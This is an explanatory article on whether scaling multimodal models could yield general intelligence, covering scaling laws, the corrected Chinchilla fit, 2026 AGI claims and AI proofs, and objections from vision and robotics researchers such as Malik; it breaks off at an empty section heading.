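# Is scaling multimodal models enough for general intelligence? The debate and the objections from vision and robotics

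## What scaling, multimodal models and general intelligence mean

In machine learning, scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power while keeping the basic method the same. Language models became capable this way, and their developers have since added images, audio and video to the text, making the models multimodal. Some researchers expect further scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad human-level ability. Critics in computer vision and robotics argue that scaling alone will not give a machine a robust grasp of the physical and social world. The best known are Jitendra Malik and Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, Yann LeCun of New York University, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT.

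Both camps use terms that have no fixed meaning. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. "Scaling" can mean text prediction alone or the whole industrial process around it, and "multimodal" rarely covers touch. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether scaling multimodal models is enough for general intelligence.

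### How a frontier multimodal model is made

A frontier multimodal model is one of the most capable general models of its time, trained on images, audio or video as well as text. Companies disclose few details about their largest models, so the clearest information on how they are built comes from smaller models with published weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such models in unusually concrete terms.

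A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. For each entry the network stores a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts, and a sentence enters the network as a sequence of these vectors.

Images don't come as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a model has to convert them to vectors in another way. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 divides an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 6,912 numbers. A single matrix multiplication turns these into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the same length as the vector for a text token, as *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes. A further term encodes the patch's position in the image. A photograph of 960 by 672 pixels becomes 280 vectors. The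 model takes sound in 40-millisecond slices of 640 measurements each and converts them to vectors of the same length. The vectors for text, image patches and sound then form one sequence.

The network that reads the sequence is a transformer, a design in which each position can draw on information from the positions before it. Its task is to predict the next token. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the training procedure checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The penalty, called the loss, is

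loss = −log p(next token | everything before it).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. This stage of training, called pretraining, shifts all the network's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

In the usual form of this training, the loss is computed only on text tokens, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains. An image of a glass tipping off a table helps the network predict the caption, but the network isn't trained to predict the next frame. Other methods do train for that. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes controlled experiments that pretrained one network on text, images and video, including video labelled with the actions that produced it. The network learned words by next-token prediction and pictures by diffusion,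 which trains a network to recover an image from noise. The paper reports that an ability to predict how scenes unfold emerged from this general training, though vision needed far more data than language.

Models also differ in when vision is added. In late fusion, the common approach, developers train a language model and a vision encoder (a network that turns images into vectors) separately, then join them. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), engineers typically pretrain the vision encoder, train a small connector between it and the finished language model while both stay frozen, tune everything together on examples of instructions and good answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Native multimodal pretraining instead mixes the different types of data early in training. It needs much more paired data and can destabilise early training, but several recent open models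 have moved towards it. For instance, Moonshot trained Kimi K3's vision encoder from scratch by next-token prediction, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026).

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine how training on images affects a model's performance on text. They trained models of several sizes on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones. From a fit to their results, they estimate that a model trained on one multimodal token for every ten of text needs about 5% more total computing power to match a text-only model's loss on text, and that a model trained on three for every ten needs about 17% more. Scores on sixteen text benchmarks stayed roughly the same. The loss also fell predictably as computing power rose, and the case for scaling rests on this regularity.

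A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably follow requests until post-training teaches it to. Google DeepMind lists three kinds of post-training data for Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from late 2025: examples of instructions with good responses, human preferences between answers, and data for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Gemma 4's post-training added a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is one way to use more computing power at answer time without changing the model's size.

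### What the training data leaves out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video in the pretraining data, but not force, touch or proprioception, the sense of one's own joint positions and movements. A video of someone opening a stuck jar shows the knuckles whiten and the lid turn. A model may learn to infer a hard grip from that, but the video doesn't record the amount of force a robot's motor would need to apply.

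Pretraining also doesn't expose the model to the consequences of its own actions. The model is trained on data that people have already recorded, and its predictions don't change what comes next in that data. A child who shoves a cup, by contrast, finds out what the shove did. Learning from this loop of sensing, moving and sensing again is called sensorimotor learning.

Reinforcement learning supplies part of this, since the model now gets results from its own attempts. But most of these results come from fields where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind mentions data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists extending such checkable rewards to images, video and records of interaction as an open problem.

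Some researchers think multimodal models lack more than data. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and a Google DeepMind researcher, argue that understanding depends on embodiment, which means having a body that acts on the world and senses both the results and its own inner states, such as hunger and temperature. Without this, in their view, a model's words lack grounding, the connection of words or internal representations to the things they stand for. They grant that more training and better designs will probably fix many of the present failures on tests, but they expect models to still lack bodily experience. This part of their case is more a proposal than a finding, because the existing benchmarks they review test only how models deal with the outside world. Nobody has yet measured what an artificial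 counterpart of hunger would add to a multimodal model.

Three kinds of system come up throughout this debate, and they differ in how much of the missing material they take in:

- A **vision-language model** (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, is a current example: it reads video and sound too, and developers tuned it for spatial and physical reasoning, but its output is text.
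- A **vision-language-action model** (VLA) is a vision-language model further trained to output robot movements. Google's RT-2 of 2023 set the pattern. To make it, Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, relates, workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots remotely through more than 130,000 tasks, a practice called teleoperation.
- A **world model** predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, present one that generates an interactive simulated world, with sound, in real time. A robot controller built on a model pretrained to predict video is a world-action model.

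These categories are already starting to overlap. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general-purpose Google model that built a simulated copy of a bin, then controlled a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot as it learned to step on the bin's pedal and throw away soda cans.

### Three claims that go by the name of scaling

"Scaling is enough" can mean at least three things:

(a) Pretraining alone is enough.

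(b) Pretraining plus reinforcement learning, tools and more computing power at answer time is enough.

(c) Some learned system at large scale is enough, whatever its data and objective.

Claim (a) looked strongest in 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could translate and answer trivia questions without training for either task. But Lee's history of what came next is evidence against (a). OpenAI needed two more years to turn the raw model into a usable chatbot, and turning chatbots into agents took further work on long reasoning, tool use and context management. All frontier developers now post-train their models. Critics of scaling sometimes argue only against (a), a position that few people building these systems still act on.

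The debate is about (b), which is harder to pin down because it covers much of the equipment around the model. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that equipment can matter. The benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same, so the gap came from the adapter, and a sceptic would have been wrong to treat the lower score as the model's limit.

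Although (b) is flexible, it requires recorded human media to remain the main source of knowledge about the world. If general intelligence turns out to require years of recorded touch, or training whose central task is to predict the results of actions, then (b) is false, but (c) may still be true.

People often defend (b) with arguments that support only (c). They most often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the lessons of AI research. *Physical AI* (2026) cites it for the view that search and learning are general methods that keep benefiting from more computation. That view applies equally to a robot learning by trial and error and a network trained on web data, so it gives no reason to prefer training on web data.

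The four critics all deny (a) and (b), at least if general intelligence includes competence in the physical world. They part company over (c).

LeCun broadly accepts (c). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-authored, recommend self-supervised learning and world models. Self-supervised learning means learning from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of it from others. Next-token prediction fits that description, so LeCun and the language-model builders agree on large-scale learning but disagree about what a system should predict. Malik can accept (c) too. He has trained walking robots by reinforcement learning in simulation, but he objects to starting with language. He argues that perception and action come first and that language builds on them.

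Brooks is more doubtful. He argues that dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch that nobody records at scale, and he credits some of deep learning's past successes to human engineering of the inputs. These arguments cast doubt on "whatever its data" and on the idea that scale accounts for most of the progress. Goldberg disagrees mainly about timing. He finds that robots have vastly less data than language models were trained on, and he recommends using conventional engineering to get robots into useful work while the data accumulate. One could accept his whole argument and still believe (c) about some later decade.

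### What counts as general intelligence

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) notes that AGI began as a term in technical papers and that its meaning has since drifted. Current definitions disagree most about whether AGI requires a body.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed purely cognitive definition. It counts a system as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To score this, Hendrycks and colleagues divide a standard psychological theory of human abilities into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model they tested in October 2025, scored 57%, with zero for the lasting storage of new memories. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind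 and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest the framework comes to testing movement is a measure of how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also defines general intelligence in terms of cognition. His forecast refers to human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In a widely used scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the same company, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

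*Physical AI* defines its goal, "physical artificial general intelligence", as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. The system must work in different bodies and learn new skills when its knowledge falls short, without being redesigned for each task. Rao, writing for Google in October 2026, a month after Brockman's remark, treats "physical AGI" as not yet achieved. The two statements are compatible because a system can meet a cognitive definition without a body.

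OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That work includes nursing, plumbing and warehouse work, so whether a system without a body could qualify depends on how much of the economy counts as manual, and on whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages.

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI. They criticize Hassabis's phrase "cognitive task" because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion, but their main objection is that humans are not general either. Evolution adapted people to a narrow range of problems, and even the best human chess player is poor at chess compared with a computer. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill in skills that humans lack. They would measure it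 by how fast a system learns a new task. This measure is useful for the question about scaling because a model that starts with a vast stock of recorded knowledge could score well on a fixed list of abilities and still be slow to learn to use an unfamiliar tool.

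## The case that scaling will be enough

People who expect scaling to produce general intelligence start from evidence that language models improve predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss falls smoothly with more parameters, training data or computing power. The loss follows a power law, so each doubling of an input cuts it by the same proportion. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range.

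*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. But the curve was steady enough that developers could train a series of small models, draw a line through the results and predict the loss of a larger one before deciding whether to pay for it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend a growing budget mostly on bigger models and only a little on more data, and GPT-3 came out of that approach.

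Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Given ten times the computing power, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens, while the new advice was to raise both by about 3.2 times. Part of the difference arose because the earlier team used one fixed training length for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used the computing budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of that size, on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

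### What it costs to lower the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their experiments in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be certain how a stranger's sentence will end. A/N^a is the penalty for the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for its limited training. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit had E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Scaling can lower only the loss above E, which is called the reducible loss.

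Halving A/N^a requires multiplying N by 2^(1/a), which is about 7.7. Halving B/D^b requires multiplying D by 2^(1/b), which is about 11.9. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much.

That figure is too high, because the published fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a chart, and found that the published formula didn't fit them. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the paper added to the error. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Halving the reducible loss then takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, or about 49 times the computing power.

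For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Halving that 0.16 would take 49 times the computing power, with a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, and would lower the loss to 1.90. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the right next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%. Another halving would multiply the computing power by 49 again. Whether a gain of about one percentage point justifies 49 times the computing power depends on how much more the model can do as a result.

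### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

The formula predicts only loss, which gives every token equal weight, so a comma counts as much as a word the argument depends on. A small drop in average loss could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from much better predictions of the few tokens that require reasoning.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave outsiders a rare look at how prediction relates to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5 on unseen data from OpenAI's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to giving the right next token a probability of about 37%, 40%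 and 47%. A modest gain in prediction went along with a very large gain in what the models could do.

No scaling law predicted that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale, in a comment reprinted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Models can also become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, where GPT-5 scores about 150. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Epoch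 AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) documents the same shift across the industry, with reasoning models bringing a one-off jump and then progress two to three times faster than that of earlier models.

Pachocki's figures also come from code alone, so they carry no information about how well a model handles images or video.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

A falling curve doesn't show that scaling will lead to general intelligence, so defenders of scaling often turn to history, particularly "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how, over seventy years of research, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and a cruder method that can use more computing power overtakes it.

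Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton concludes that researchers should rely on search and learning, which seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

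The essay is a good argument against programming a theory of objects or gravity into a robot by hand. It is weaker support for claim (b), pretraining plus reinforcement learning and tools, because it does not favour recorded media over other sources of experience. Sutton has since made clear that he does not think a general system should learn from text on the web.

### Prediction as a route to understanding

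Another argument, about what prediction does to the network, fills part of that gap. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in interviews in 2023. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A model that reliably predicts the name, he argued, must have followed the plot.

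Pachocki makes the argument in terms of compression. The better a program predicts a file, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so prediction and compression are equivalent. Suppose a file lists the position of Mars on every night for a century. One could store all 36,500 entries, or just the laws of orbital motion and a starting position. The second file is far shorter, so pressure to compress the data pushes a program toward finding the laws.

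Some experiments support this. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

But the argument holds strictly only for a perfect predictor, and a real one can predict well using shortcuts. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a case close to the Mars example by training a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law. Instead, it produced strange formulas that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. So a model can predict orbits accurately without learning the law that generates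 them, and the same may be true for video of falling cups.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued in a public debate with LeCun in late 2025 that language models do understand, that a simple training objective can produce complex abilities with enough scale, and that the models' results in competition mathematics were hard to explain otherwise. LeCun disagreed, and wants machines to learn to predict the world in a different way.

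### Do different kinds of data lead to the same picture of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the argument most specific to multimodal models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data the networks learned from. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. Under this hypothesis, pictures and sentences would be like those shadows because both are produced by the same underlying world.

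To test this, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models. For each photograph, they listed the other photographs that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, they listed the other captions that the language model placed nearest. They then counted how many photographs in the first list had their captions in the second. This overlap grew as the language models became better at predicting text. They suggest that this happens because a network that must handle many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and training favours simple solutions.

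If they are right, a model trained mainly on text has already learned much of what it needs to model the visible world, and each kind of data makes the others more useful. That would strongly support claim (b). But the best overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some information exists in only one medium (for example, no description conveys everything about seeing a total eclipse) and that robotics has not shown the same convergence.

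Later tests give the hypothesis less support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size alone. After a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappears, though the networks still agree about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that even this agreement weakens when the comparison covers far more images and captions than the original test, and that what remains is mostly coarse overlap in meaning. Such overlap, like agreement that a cup resembles a mug, is much less than a shared model of what happens when either one slides off a table.

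*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models converge but proposes that they converge on the structure of language instead. A supplementary check on vision and language models gives this some support, though the measure it uses has known limitations. Such convergence would complicate the case for scaling, because vision models that moved towards the categories of language would also take on its gaps, and language describes grip, weight and texture poorly.

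### Who expects it, and when

Demis Hassabis, often cited as a believer in scaling, thinks it could be enough for AGI but leans towards thinking it won't be. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* reports that in December 2025 he called for developers to scale current systems as far as possible, because scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety of the AGI system". He also said that he expected AGI to need one or two further breakthroughs.

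His forecast has since shortened. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He has proposed a demanding test for AGI, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. In November, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can.

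These forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't settle how it will be built. Hassabis told Axios in May that all the leading labs are focused on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that materially speeds up its own development (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Someone can expect AGI by 2028 because they expect AI to help find the missing ideas, rather than because they think none are missing.

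### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that critics underestimated the method comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which optimization problems computers can approximately solve. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me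 near the finish line".

These proofs show that models trained on human text can do more than rearrange what humans have already written. Nobody had found the hard part of the proofs before, so it was not in the training data.

The results support (b) much better than (a), the claim that pretraining alone is enough. The systems that found them were trained with extensive reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

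Hassabis has also long asked for a system that comes up with important conjectures of its own, which is slightly different from proof. Proofs also don't involve physical problems such as friction or slipping fingers. The 2026 results make it more likely that scaled systems can match people at abstract thought, but they barely change the odds that such systems can fold laundry.

### How much of the progress was scaling?

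Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, later co-founded Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed. That figure includes post-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), but because it covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more. Even so, a run of 10^26 operations is about 170 times larger than Chinchilla's, which took about 6 × 10^23.

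The statement counts against (a), and so does the history of OpenAI's pretraining losses. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The split seems more even for open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the open frontier. Pretraining has since become more important again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and the start of this year. Some of that acceleration could be an artefact, because the set of unseen code is small.

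The effect of Kaplan's statement on (b) depends on what the algorithms changed. A better optimizer, or a design that activates only part of the network for each token, reaches the same loss with fewer operations, which would shrink A and B in the formula above. The system would still learn from recorded media and reinforcement learning, so this would not change (b), but testing it would take less compute. LeCun and Malik ask for a change in what models learn from or learn to predict, which an efficiency gain does not provide.

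But the case for (b) becomes somewhat less certain. The scaling law predicts how the loss changes as N and D grow and the method stays fixed, and its reliability made it persuasive. No comparable law predicts when someone will find the next good algorithm. If most of the recent progress came from new ideas, then a forecast that it will continue assumes that people will keep finding them.

The effects of scale and new ideas are hard to separate, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little in small training runs and help much only in large ones. In his made-up example, a design saves a tenth of the computation at 10^20 operations and three quarters at 10^25. Finding such ideas also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains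 much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45, so doubling the computing power alone speeds up progress by about 37%. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more chips would still tend to win, but partly because it could run more experiments.

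### Dissent from inside the field

Many AI researchers doubted this before the latest results. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question did not separate (a) from (b), and respondents answered it before reasoning models had shown most of what they could do. The survey is good evidence that most researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but only weak evidence about whether they were right.

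Sutskever's dissent carries more weight because few people did more to make scaling work. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what AI can do. His main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, while a classmate who practised for 100 hours goes on to have the better career.

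OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply since February, which seems to contradict Sutskever. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) interprets the figures as evidence that pretraining never stalled and only became boring next to reinforcement learning. But Kaplan says better algorithms drove most of the industry's recent progress. If the same is true of OpenAI's gains, Sutskever was right about where they would come from, though he may have been wrong about how different the new ideas would have to be. WeirdML's trend has not accelerated, which still gives some support to his complaint about generalization, although Epoch AI cautions that there is only about a year of older data for comparison.

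Sutton is a surprising dissenter, because many defenders of scaling cite his essay. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. He does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world and the model gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong. He granted that language models exploit massive computation, but said they also depend on human knowledge, which he had warned against in his essay. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

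Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution supplied the starting point, and Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude practical substitute for evolution. On this view, reinforcement learning can come after pretraining, as it now does in every frontier model.

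The reply answers Sutton's complaint about imitation better than his complaint about learning from experience. Today's models learn by trial and error in training, but their weights normally stay fixed once people start using them. A model that misuses an unfamiliar tool can keep notes on what went wrong, but the next time it uses the tool, its network is the same and it has gained only what it could put into words in the notes.

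## Jitendra Malik's case that intelligence starts with perception and action

Sutton's complaint that language models never learn what happens when they act has an older counterpart in computer vision. In August 2021, Stanford University held a workshop to launch a research centre for foundation models, Stanford's term for models that developers train on broad data at large scale and then adapt to many tasks. The centre's founding report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021), had just announced a paradigm shift in AI. Malik told the workshop that the word "foundation" was "horribly wrong". Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, quote him as calling the models "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever".

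### What he disputed and what he granted

Malik then made a narrower case in writing. In his *Response on "Foundation Models"*, he rejects the claim that large language models "provide a template for all of AI research", but acknowledges that the Stanford group may not have meant to go that far. He grants that the models are very useful for translation and speech recognition. He does not object to transformers, and he likes the idea of training one big general model and then fine-tuning it for particular tasks.

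Malik's own group used pretraining early. In 2014 it built R-CNN, which finds and names the objects in a photograph. The group first trained a network on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and then fine-tuned it on PASCAL, a much smaller set that also marks where each object is. So Malik accepts pretraining as a method but objects to what goes into it. He says a broad AI needs, among other things, perception, acting in a physical world, models of commonsense physics, theories of other people's minds, and language tied to all of these. He thought that neglecting many of them was unlikely to lead to "wide" AI.

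Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, the centre's director, answered that October in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They said they did not believe that foundation models alone were the foundation of AI. The word "foundation" implies something unfinished, and Liang had already called the models "shaky foundations" in Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). The two also quoted Malik's list with approval, but they argued that foundation models could have grounding too. Their examples were CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text on the internet, and MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech.

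By the end of 2021, the two sides agreed that a general system needs grounding but disagreed about whether recorded pictures and video can supply it.

### From moving animals to talking ones

Malik gave his fullest account in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023) summarizes. He dates the beginning of intelligence to about 550 million years ago, when the first multicellular animals that could move appeared. Moving let them find food in new places, but only if they could tell where to go, so perception became useful. Malik borrows a slogan from the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see."

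Hands and tool use came much later, and symbolic language later still. By most estimates language is less than a million years old, under 0.2% of the time since those first moving animals. Malik infers that language developed from existing abilities and gets its meaning from them. If so, a model that starts with language would lack the abilities that give language its meaning.

The dates show only the order in which these abilities evolved, not that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Malik next argues that the older abilities are also the harder ones. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by noting that evolution has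 refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent and fairly thin addition.

In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jitendra Malik*, Malik said people underestimate how hard vision is because nearly all visual processing happens outside awareness, whereas they are conscious of the effort of proving a theorem or playing chess. He also described a "fallacy of the successful first step". He said that in many vision problems you can get half of the solution in a minute and 90% in a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may not come in your lifetime. By 2023 he was contrasting AI's success on language-heavy exams with its difficulty driving and handling objects. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Jitendra Malik*, he listed ordinary kitchen tasks that a young person can do and robots could not.

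The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this pattern well. Theorem proving was one of Malik's two examples of a task that only seems harder than seeing, and machines reached the frontier of mathematics before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. But the gap could instead be due to data. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and computers can check proofs, while nobody has recorded people working with their hands on anything like that scale. If data are the problem, the gap should close as robot data accumulate, however old the skill is. Malik partly accepts this. In the abstract of his lecture *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development* (Malik, 2024), he wrote that learning approaches in robotics "are held up by the lack of 'big data'" of the kind available for language and vision.

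### What children add to the argument

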